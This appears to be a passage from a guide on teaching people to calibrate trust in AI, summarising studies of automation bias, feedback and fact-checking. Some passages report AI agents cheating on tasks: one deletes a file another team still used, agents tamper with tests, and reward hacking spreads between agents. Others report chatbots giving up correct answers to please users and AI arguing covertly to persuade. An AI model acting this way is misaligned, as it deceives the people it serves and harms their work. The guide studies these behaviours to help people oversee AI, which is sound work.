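A teacher can fix much of this by also asking the tool for a written list of the countries of Africa. Before the class sees the map, pupils predict how good the map and the list will be. They then check both against an atlas. If the map is bad and the list is good, they have seen that the two tasks call for different levels of trust. If both are good, the lesson still works because the pupils have tested their predictions.

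The Charleston district's own course for students has a better example than the map, a chatbot that cites nonexistent studies while helping with a research paper. Students are likely to encounter this error in their own work, and an invented study looks like a real one until somebody searches for it.

### Which system, and for which task

Another difficulty with teaching about "AI" is that AI systems differ enormously from one another. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, cheat to complete ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

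Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. A learner who believed that "AI agents cheat about a third of the time" would be off by about 30 percentage points for each of these two models.

Models from the same company can behave differently. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so someone with an opinion of "Gemini" would need to know which model they were using. A single model's scores can also differ from one hazard to another. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on Gray Swan's test of sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, and 30.7% on its test of dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users.

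Even a figure for one model and one kind of behaviour depends on the circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When they could see from the record that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. The kind of task may matter too. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks. A model needed to cheat only once to count, so the rates could still be low, but the result is a reason not to assume that the 0.8% figure applies to every task.

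The 0.8% figure is also not an error rate, because an agent can work honestly and still get the answer wrong. And a figure for agents is very little help in predicting whether a chatbot will name the right television station. The question "Can I trust AI?" is therefore too broad to have a useful answer. Learners can find out much more by asking whether a particular version of a system is reliable enough for a particular task, with the tools and information it has been given.

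### A lesson that will last two years

Puppart and Aru's paper includes the text their pupils read in October 2024, parts of which are now dated. The text warned that ChatGPT may get even simple mathematical and logical problems wrong. Two years later, an OpenAI model was solving open problems in mathematics. The warning may still hold for some cheap or old models, but a pupil who remembers it as "AI is bad at maths" is now badly calibrated. The text also recommended adding "Solve step by step" to a prompt, but many newer models work step by step without being asked. Its advice to verify doubtful facts in other sources has lasted much better.

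The lessons most likely to last are explanations that predict where errors will occur. For example, a chatbot without search is weak on rare facts, whichever company makes it. From this, the editor of the television reference book can also work out what should change when the publisher connects the chatbot to a search engine. The rule "Chatbots are bad at obscure programmes" gives no such guidance, and would become false once the chatbot was connected.

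Missing information will also keep causing errors. If a user asks whether a contract allows early termination and attaches only the first half, a better model may notice the gap, but it can't read the missing pages. The French pupils practised with a similar problem when they worked on incomplete prompts. Learners can check for missing information before they see an answer.

For agents, the equivalent is a gap between the task and how someone checks it. An agent told to make a program pass its tests might fix the program or tamper with the tests. Rates of cheating will change with each new model, but learners can always ask whether a task could look finished without being done. For the shared store, they would ask what had been deleted, since the amount of free space can't show that.

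Learners should also know that a confident tone is weak evidence that an answer is correct, and should practise checking answers against the question, as the puzzle about the four ages required. Both can be taught with any system that still makes mistakes. The teacher should say how often the current system makes mistakes on the task, because a class that sees only errors will reject too many correct answers. Based on their results, Puppart and Aru similarly recommend that future lessons cover the tasks at which language models are reliable.

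Screenshots, model names, error rates and tips for writing prompts belong on a separate, dated sheet. The teacher can choose ten questions for it from the learners' real work before seeing how the system answers them, which keeps the teacher from picking only failures or only successes. Ten questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but enough to show that an example has gone out of date.

Someone has to rerun the questions before each course. If the system now gets an old example right, the teacher can show both answers with their dates and ask students which parts of their trust in the system should change. A school that can't find an hour a term for this would do better to drop the examples than to keep teaching old ones.

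## Practice with real errors and feedback

Trainers can arrange for a system to fail during the course, when nothing depends on it, and then tell learners which of its answers were wrong. Learners who have only heard about the system's failures will encounter their first real one at work. Experiments support both practicing with real failures and giving feedback on them. They also show that people learn rather specific things from this training, so the choice of failures matters.

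### A first failure that does no harm

The usual test uses a simulated spacecraft. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) asked engineering students to look after the spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and other readings. They had already learned to find faults by hand in a four-hour session.

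All the students were warned that the aid might fail and told to cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly throughout training for half of them, but failed to flag two out of ten faults for the other half. The students in this second group wrote down each fault they noticed, and every 20 minutes the experimenter told them how they had done.

The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of those who had received only the warning, 80% failed to react before the cabin reached a critical state, compared with 18.2% of those who had met failures in training. The analysis covered just 23 students, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. At the next silent failure, three faults later, the figures were 22.2% and 18.2%. By then the warning-only group had also seen the aid fail, and once seems to have been enough. So the training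 mainly let students meet their first failure where it did no harm. That would have been very valuable on the *Royal Majesty*, but is much less so for someone whose chatbot makes a minor mistake every day.

On the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair. Students who had experienced silent failures were just as likely to make this mistake. They had checked the readings more often while no alarm was on, about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for the other students, but both groups checked only about 60% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis.

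In a companion experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained students with false diagnoses instead of silent failures. The students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than a group that had received only a warning, but looked at the readings no more often when the aid was silent. In Lee and See's terms, the students' trust had high functional specificity. This is desirable, but it means that a course has to include a failure of every function learners will rely on.

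*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested whether seeing a fault-finding aid make an early error made people less likely to accept a later one. The 88 students in the study had all first passed a test in finding faults by hand. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early error accepted the final one, compared with nine of the other 44. The early error also lowered students' stated trust and led them to check more. Their trust gradually recovered as the aid kept getting diagnoses right, but the extra checking lasted for the whole session.

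These results seem to contradict a well-known review from the same year. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey took part in all three experiments, so he clearly knew this line of work when he co-wrote the review. The two can be reconciled if "prevented" means eliminated, since some students who had experienced failures still made errors. Five of the 11 who accepted the final wrong diagnosis in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Most of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in, a problem that training people to check more often won't fix.

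Parasuraman and Manzey also say that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. This fits the experiments, because practice with an aid that always works gives people no reason to check it. The spacecraft studies are good reason to expect fewer errors after people practice with an aid that sometimes fails, at least on the same day. We can't tell from them whether the effect would last through a month of correct diagnoses.

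### When the system argues back

The students in the simulator could check a diagnosis against the readings. Someone who asks a chatbot a question often has nothing to check the answer against, and the chatbot can argue that its answer is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people's reliance changes in this situation.

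Participants answered tricky two-choice questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. On average, they got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. Depending on the group, the adviser was right about all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, which is called ground-truth feedback.

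The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| | Adviser had been right every time | Right half the time | Wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, participant sure and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, participant sure and right | 38% | – | 48% |
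| Experiment 4: feedback, participant sure, AI adviser | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4: feedback, participant sure, human adviser | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people followed an AI with a good record much more than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record had no detectable effect, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Almost half of the people without feedback gave up a correct answer they had been very sure of to follow an AI that had been wrong four times in a row. The first two experiments took place at different times, but the third assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern.

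The 67% in the third experiment is less reassuring than it looks, because the AI's final answer was always false. Two-thirds of the people who had seen the AI be right four times then gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, compared with 38% of those who saw the same AI but never learned that it had been right. Confirming the AI's good record therefore made people more likely to accept its next mistake. Their trust was reasonable given what they had seen, but a course that stops after a run of successes will leave its learners in the same position.

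Feedback on an adviser's record also can't show which of its answers are wrong. In the first experiment, the AI changed people's minds on the fifth question 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one. The feedback had changed how readily people accepted advice in general, as a warning does, though in the right direction for the adviser they had. The change was still incomplete. People who had seen the AI fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them took its advice on a question they were unsure about. Jones and colleagues put the rate expected by chance at about 40%.

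People notice some errors without being told. On the first four questions of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, participants without feedback accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. Yet those who had resisted several false answers trusted the AI just as much at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. That caution would have been reasonable, because when participants were at least 90% sure of an answer to these questions, they were wrong 45% of the time.

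In one version of the third experiment, the AI only stated its answer in one line, without a conversation. In that version, 17% of people changed their minds on the final question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. An exercise built from screenshots, like the one Puppart and Aru used, may therefore make a chatbot's errors easier to resist than they are in real use.

In the fourth experiment, some of the advisers were other participants, who had the same instructions to persuade as the AI. Across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 65%. The AI had the advantage from the first disagreement, before any adviser had a track record. On the last question, an AI that had been right on every earlier question persuaded people 90% of the time, compared with 55% for an AI that had been right on half. For human advisers the figures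 were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance. These results don't show that people would prefer a chatbot to a doctor, because the human advisers knew no more than the people they were advising. When the human advisers argued for true answers, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. Their poor explanations may be why a good record didn't clearly help them.

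These experiments each lasted a single session and used AI that deliberately argued for false answers, and participants had no financial stake in being right. An ordinary chatbot's errors may be easier or harder to resist. The high initial trust is probably the most useful finding for a trainer, since it suggests that most learners will trust a chatbot without first seeing it succeed repeatedly.

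### Learning what a sign means

People can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones if a visible cue accompanies the errors. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots and how confident it was. Participants said whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only clue. Its confidence was fairly accurate for one group, too high for another, too low for a third, and reversed for the fourth, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

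Over 50 trials, the first three groups went from being right 55% to 62% of the time to 86% to 88%. The researchers describe what changed with a simple model, in which *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is how likely the person thinks it is to be right:

log[*v*/(1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* log[*c*/(1 − *c*)]

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* is how much attention they pay to the AI's confidence. Beginners had a *b* of about 0.6, so when the AI said it was 50% sure, they thought it was right about 65% of the time. By the end, the group with the overconfident AI had a *b* of about −1.9, which lowered that estimate to 13%. Their *w* had also increased several-fold. They had become more suspicious of this AI in general and much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, a skill that feedback on its overall record can't teach.

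The group with reversed confidence improved too, from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members never really learned the pattern. Feedback works less well when it contradicts what people expect a signal to mean. The experiment's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Chatbot users rarely get such a clear signal, so they are in a worse position than any of these groups.

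### Knowing how good one's own judgement is

To override a system sensibly, people also need to know how often they are right themselves. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an attempt to teach this to 300 novices, who judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They saw the right answer after each of 100 images, then an AI's prediction after each of another 100, and finally judged 180 images with neither.

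The AI was right about 94% of the time, and all the participants knew this. One group saw only its verdicts. Another saw probabilities that matched its accuracy, mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious because the researchers had trained the AI on human judgements.

Only the cautious display improved people's calibration on the final images. That group's calibration error, measured by the reliability component of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups stayed near 0.065. Participants were initially right about 70% of the time, but their confidence was within ten percentage points of complete certainty on almost half of their answers. Unlike an AI that was nearly always certain, with good reason, the cautious AI gave them an example of the doubt appropriate to their own accuracy.

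The gain was narrow, though. Accuracy rose by about three points in every group, and the people who saw the cautious display got no better than the others at telling hard images from easy ones. They seem to have lowered their certainty for hard and easy images alike. The same display might have harmed a learner who started out underconfident.

A trainer also should not secretly make an AI look less certain than it is. The paper warns against this and says that the accurate probabilities should stay available, with any adjustment made openly. This matters especially in a course on calibrated trust, because learners who discovered the change would have good reason to stop trusting the course. A trainer could label the display "toned down for practice", but the adjustment might not work as well once learners know about it. The older method is to show learners how often they were right when they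 said they were 90% sure. It involves no deception, but each person often needs to answer 100 or more questions before the figures mean much.

### Feedback that changes nothing

Learners may also see the right answer and not change their beliefs. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each answer, people learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, their estimate did not change.

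Some of this was probably sensible. A person who has already seen a lot of a system shouldn't change their mind much over one more answer. The researchers' benchmark makes this precise. If someone starts by expecting the system to be right with probability *p*₀, and holds this view as firmly as if they had already seen *S* answers, then after *k* right answers and *m* wrong ones they should expect

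(*Sp*₀ + *k*) / (*S* + *k* + *m*).

With *p*₀ at 80% and *S* at 10, one right answer should raise the estimate to about 82%, and one wrong answer should lower it to about 73%. Many people would round the first change to zero. In the experiment, participants did change their reports more often when the outcome was more surprising, and less often when the AI had been right.

But rounding can't explain all the unchanged estimates. People who never changed their estimate across 30 answers ended each task an average of 29.5 percentage points from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21.1 for everyone else. Both groups had started about equally far off and had seen equally surprising results. Neither scores on an AI literacy questionnaire nor a liking for effortful thinking predicted whose estimates would stay the same over a task. A trainer therefore can't use these measures to identify such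 learners beforehand and has to watch their estimates during the course. Biswas and colleagues suggest, but did not test, running totals and prompts to reflect.

Running totals look promising because ten answers together can change an estimate enough to be worth reporting. If the person in the example sees five right answers and five wrong ones, their estimate should fall from 80% to 65%.

### A practice course

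Nobody has tested a complete course based on these findings, and the numbers below are only a reasonable starting point. In the publisher example, editors use a chatbot with a search engine to answer questions about programmes, summarise documents and look for mistakes in finished entries. The chatbot is right about 95% of the time.

| Round | Tasks | Failures | When editors see the right answer |
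|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting failures | 10 | 3, one for each function | Straight after each decision |
| Learning the signs | 40 | 12 | Straight after each decision, with a running total every ten |
| Realistic practice | 60, spread over several weeks | About 3, the chatbot's usual rate | After every ten |
| Ordinary work | No fixed number | Whatever happens | When the editor looks up a sample |

The first round has to cover all three functions because people may not apply what they learn about one to another. The failures might be a wrong station name, a summary that leaves out an important condition, and an error the chatbot misses in an entry. A course that used only wrong station names could leave editors as unprepared for the missed error as the students in the companion experiment were for an aid that stayed silent.

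The trainer should try questions beforehand to find mistakes the chatbot actually makes, because invented mistakes may have giveaway signs that real ones lack. Editors should talk to the chatbot themselves instead of reading screenshots. The rounds also need some correct answers that look odd, or editors will learn to reject anything surprising. At least one failure should follow a long run of successes, because Jones and colleagues found that participants were most easily misled at that point.

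In the second round, 30% of the answers are wrong. At the chatbot's usual error rate, 40 tasks would contain only two errors, too few for anyone to learn what they have in common. But practising with so many errors can make people too suspicious, so the trainer has to tell them the rate and explain its effect. Suppose 60% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones have no link to a source. In the second round, an answer without a link will be wrong 72% of the time, so rejecting it makes sense. In ordinary work it will be wrong only 24% of the time, so a missing link is a good reason to check the answer but not enough to reject it.

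Editors should commit to a decision before they see the right answer. The trainer then points out anything visible that might have revealed the error. If there was nothing, the trainer should say so, because an editor who hunts for a sign that doesn't exist will find a false one. After every ten tasks, editors write down how often they expect the chatbot to be right on each type of task and compare this with the running total. If an editor's estimates stay the same while the totals change, the trainer should discuss why with them.

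The trainer then gives feedback less often, because editors won't have anyone to give them the answers at work. The evidence for this step is indirect. In Reichenbach and colleagues' study, participants kept doing extra checks after the early failure, and the caution people learned from the cell images lasted through 180 images without feedback. Both tests took place on the same day as the practice, so the third round runs over several weeks. If an editor's discernment drops as feedback becomes less frequent, the trainer can restore feedback for another 20 tasks.

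Every round should also include a few tasks without the chatbot. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that handing control back to operators now and then prevents complacency. These tasks also give the editors an up-to-date record of how often they are right on their own, which they need when deciding whether to overrule the chatbot.

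### Rare failures

If a system is wrong 5% of the time, each editor needs to do about 60 realistic tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. That number rises to about 3,000 if the system fails once in 1,000 cases. Almost no one will see such a rare failure in a course unless the trainer stages it, and many people will never see one at work.

Staged failures can continue after the course if people have agreed to them. But if an organisation stages a failure in one of every 50 cases and real failures occur in one of every 1,000, about 20 of every 21 failures people meet will be exercises, and they may start to treat the real ones as exercises too. People should therefore have to deal with each failure fully before they find out whether it was staged.

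Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the failure would be. A publisher could reasonably accept one wrong date in 1,000, but a ship's owner couldn't reasonably accept the same rate of groundings.

### Questions without a known answer

Some questions can't be answered for years, such as whether a new series will still have viewers in a decade. The experiments without feedback suggest that people will learn very little about an adviser's reliability from such questions, however many they ask. Nor can people reliably judge the adviser by whether they confidently disagree with it, because Jones and colleagues' participants were often sure and wrong.

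Trainers usually avoid a long wait for results by using old cases, such as series that began ten years ago. But the chatbot's training data may include the outcomes, which would make it look far better at forecasting than it is. Forecasts that come due within a few weeks avoid this problem, but they test a slightly different skill from long-range forecasting, so editors should carry over only part of the trust the chatbot earns on them.

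Editors can also record their own impressions of an AI's accuracy. In the second of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people without feedback rated an AI that had always been right as making fewer errors than one that had always been wrong, even though they followed both equally. Asking for such a rating before the next question, rather than after the final one, might bring people's behaviour closer to what they had noticed, and this would be easy to test.

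Contested questions of value should stay out of the scored exercises, which would only teach editors to agree with whoever wrote the key.

### A new model after the course

Companies replace models often, and the people who took the course may not notice. It happened to Jones and colleagues themselves. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, the model in their first three experiments, so they used GPT-5 in the fourth. Under questioning, GPT-4.5 had sometimes given up the position it was supposed to defend, nearly always when that position was false. A participant could have learned that an adviser who backs down was probably wrong to begin with. GPT-5 didn't back down once in 702 conversations, so someone waiting for that sign would have waited in vain. (Even with the older model, this would be a risky rule for ordinary use, where a chatbot may drop a correct answer just to please the user.)

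A change like this is more dangerous when the old model had a good record, because people keep trusting the new one as much. Adjusting seems even harder when a familiar sign now means the opposite, since many people in Li and Steyvers' experiment never got used to reversed confidence. Those participants had to overcome an assumption they brought with them, so unlearning a lesson from a course might be easier or harder.

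An announced model change should therefore prompt a short test. The publisher could keep 20 questions of one type, with known answers that aren't online, and put them to each new version. If the new model is still right 95% of the time, it has about an 8% chance of getting three or more wrong. If its accuracy has fallen to 80%, that chance is about 79%. Three or more errors are a fair reason to pause and test further, though the test would usually miss a drop to 90%.

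A new model may get the same total score as the old one but fail in different places, so someone should also read the wrong answers and compare them with the signs the editors learned. If those signs no longer match the errors, the editors need to repeat the round of 40 tasks using the new model's mistakes.

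## Teaching people to check an AI's answer

The trainer on a practice course has an answer key, but an editor at work has to find another way to check the chatbot's answer. A course can teach a four-step routine for this. The editor decides whether the stakes justify a check, commits to an answer of their own, looks for evidence outside the conversation, and then accepts the chatbot's answer, rejects it or passes the question on to someone else.

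### Deciding whether to check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking AI output, 75% said they did it at least sometimes. Many sensibly checked work that mattered and skipped trivial uses. About 11% checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check only when an answer looks wrong will miss errors that are hard to spot.

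In practice, checking seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong, and a web search button on the same page. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Eighty-two people looked at ordinary web pages on all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots checked less, but whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to how much people checked. Each question carried the same small reward, so the experiment can't show how people respond to higher stakes. It suggests that an employer shouldn't leave checking to each person's habits.

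The employer can use a simple rule instead. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong answers a check catches, *L* the loss avoided by catching one, and *k* the cost of the check. Without checking, the expected loss per answer is *eL*. With checking, it is *e*(1 − *c*)*L* + *k*. The check therefore pays when

*e* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose a wrong date in the printed book takes the publisher an hour of staff time to deal with, and a two-minute check catches 80% of wrong dates. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes on average, so it is just worth doing. If the chatbot is right 99% of the time, the saving drops to about half a minute, and the check is no longer worth doing. But a false statement that a presenter had a fraud conviction might take 500 hours to deal with. Even at 99% accuracy, that would justify spending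 up to four hours on a check with the same catch rate.

False alarms also take time. If the check also flags 5% of correct dates, and each false alarm takes ten minutes to clear up, the editor loses another half a minute per answer at 95% accuracy. That is enough to make checking dates a slight waste of time.

The publisher can work this out for each kind of entry and give editors a short list of what to check. Editors should also check a random sample of the other answers, perhaps one in twenty, because otherwise nobody will notice if *e* rises after a change to the chatbot.

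### Answering first

Cognitive forcing designs interrupt people's automatic acceptance of an AI's advice. Some make people answer before they see the advice, while others delay the advice or make people pause before deciding. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations, at least for one-off decisions. But the paper also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of the three forcing designs reduced the AI's influence.

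The editor's own answer is useful because the chatbot hasn't influenced it. If the two answers differ, the editor has a reason to check further, but not to overrule the chatbot. If the editor is right 70% of the time and the chatbot 95%, the editor is right in only 11% of their disagreements.

People often abandon their answer when an AI disagrees, even if they wrote it down first. In Chen, Luo and Sra's *Engaging with AI* (2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer gave it up 94 times out of 203, or 46%. When the AI was right and they had started wrong, they corrected themselves 200 times out of 481, or 42%. Overall, they went from 65% right to 68%, while the AI alone scored 77.5%. Everyone answered alone first, so the study can't show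 whether doing so helped. Writing down a reason too may help, because it gives people something to weigh against the AI's argument.

Answering first also takes time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read seven documents and write an essay on whether a city should accept a company's offer over polluted water. Some could use a chatbot only in the first third of the session, some throughout, some only in the last third, and some not at all. The table gives the average essay scores, which mostly reflect the number of valid arguments.

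| Time allowed | Chatbot first | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot last | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

People given ten minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given thirty scored higher if they began alone. This reversal was statistically significant, but the differences between the thirty-minute groups were not. With thirty minutes, people who got the chatbot after working alone also wrote essays that were less one-sided than those of people who never had it. Some had argued only against the offer until the chatbot supplied points in favour of it.

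The researchers found no case in their own testing where this chatbot misrepresented the documents, so the experiment shows how answering first affects people's thinking but gives little evidence about whether they catch errors. A hurried editor can keep the first answer short, since a station name and a rough percentage take ten seconds.

People can't always have an answer ready beforehand, for example when an AI proposes a plan for a long report. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about such a plan before judging the AI's draft. Among 214 participants, asking what the plan assumed reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, and combining the two questions was no improvement. But participants thought the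 "what if" question was more helpful, so a trainer who relied on feedback forms would probably have chosen the less effective exercise.

### Looking outside the conversation

Lateral reading means leaving a source to see what others say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew described the practice after watching professional fact-checkers, who quickly left an unfamiliar website to look it up elsewhere, while historians and students tended to stay and study the page. A chatbot's answer needs a slightly different method, because it may draw on many sources or none. The learner has to pick out a single claim and look for independent evidence about it.

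To check which station first showed *To Serve and Protect*, the editor should search for the programme without including the chatbot's answer, since including it will favour pages that mention both. A broadcaster's archive or a newspaper listing from the time is good evidence. Three fan sites that copied the same sentence count as one source.

If the chatbot gives a link, the editor should open it and check that the page supports the claim, though *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that even a genuine source can be hard to find or inspect. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), one student who had received invented references described asking for a link and checking that the paper existed. This catches invented references, but a real paper may still not support the claim. In the same study, 91.6% of students endorsed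 verifying AI output, but they reported less progress in judging whether it was accurate.

Checking a chatbot's answer against other web pages doesn't guarantee a better answer. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the number of ordinary web pages people opened did not predict their accuracy. One reason is that the researchers had chosen questions with conflicting or misleading search results. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot sometimes said the *Anopheles* mosquito. Many web pages confirm that mosquitoes kill huge numbers of people, so a reader who missed the word "single" could check the wrong answer and become more convinced of it. Teachers should therefore have learners reread the question before deciding that a page has answered it.

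People in that experiment also rarely opened the chatbot's own links, which made up 1% of the ordinary pages they visited. Those who consulted another AI tool were more accurate overall, but the connection was clear only when the first chatbot had been right. A second AI may have helped people accept correct answers without helping them notice wrong ones.

*CANDY* (2025) had a more encouraging result. Participants judged Chinese claims unaided, with a search engine, with GPT-4o, or with a version of GPT-4o that could retrieve web pages, and the last group was the most accurate overall. An AI can therefore help learners find evidence, provided they read it.

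### Why questioning the chatbot is a weak check

Chatbots often give up correct answers under pressure, so asking "Are you sure?" is an unreliable check, though it is quicker than searching an archive. *Certainty robustness* (2026) cites earlier work in which this question frequently made models change their answers and often lowered their accuracy. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that models abandoned right answers when challenged without a supporting argument, and that neither challenging them nor asking again corrected wrong ones. If a chatbot drops 30% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones when challenged, a change of answer is no evidence of whether the first answer was right.

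A chatbot can also defend a wrong answer very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. On policy questions, the AI shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more on average, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7p more.

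The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Listeners were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up. An editor who keeps asking for reasons may collect a lot of claims without getting better at telling which are true.

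These systems had instructions to persuade, which an ordinary chatbot usually lacks, and people chose to take part in the conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to daily use. They gave 3,160 people an AI assistant for eight weeks. In one group, the assistant covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, though a broader scale showed a small effect. Among people who had used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

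The covert assistant seldom got the chance to argue. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention of basic income. But lack of exposure doesn't fully explain its small effect. If the assistant had no effect on those people, its average effect on the others was about 0.06 standard deviations, far below the 0.36 from the open conversation. The assistant usually made its point only in passing. In an earlier test, the researchers gave it similar instructions about social media and paid people to discuss that subject, and views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations.

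Together, these studies suggest that a chatbot is most persuasive in a sustained conversation about the disputed point. Someone who cross-examines a chatbot starts that kind of conversation. They may also learn little from it, since Jones and colleagues found that people couldn't adjust to an arguing chatbot's reliability unless someone told them the right answers. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but by then an editor may already have sent the book to the printer.

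It is still worth asking a chatbot "Where does it say that?" because the answer can lead to a page outside the conversation. If the editor wants a model to compare two answers, it is better to present both in a new conversation without saying whose they are. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accepted a conflicting answer more often when a user raised it as an objection than when both answers appeared together. Presenting them this way makes the comparison fairer, but the model may still lack the relevant fact.

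### Accepting, rejecting or passing the question on

After a check, the editor may have found a reason to doubt the answer. How much doubt is appropriate depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose a check catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of right ones. With *f* for the share of right answers it flags, the probability that a flagged answer is wrong is

*ec* / [*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*].

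The table shows what happens with 10,000 answers.

| The AI is right | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Chance that a flagged answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 95% of the time | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 99% of the time | 80 | 495 | 14% |

The check is equally good in every row, but a flagged answer is much less likely to be wrong when errors are rare. With the most accurate AI, an editor who rejected every flagged answer would throw out 495 right answers to remove 80 wrong ones.

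When errors are rare, a flag should therefore lead to a second check. If that check has the same catch and false-alarm rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, an answer flagged by both has a 93% chance of being wrong when the AI is 95% accurate, and a 72% chance when it is 99% accurate. Independent checks are hard to find because websites and chatbots often share mistakes.

At 95% accuracy, about one in 90 answers that pass a check is still wrong. That error rate is acceptable for a broadcast date but perhaps not for a statement that could lead to a lawsuit.

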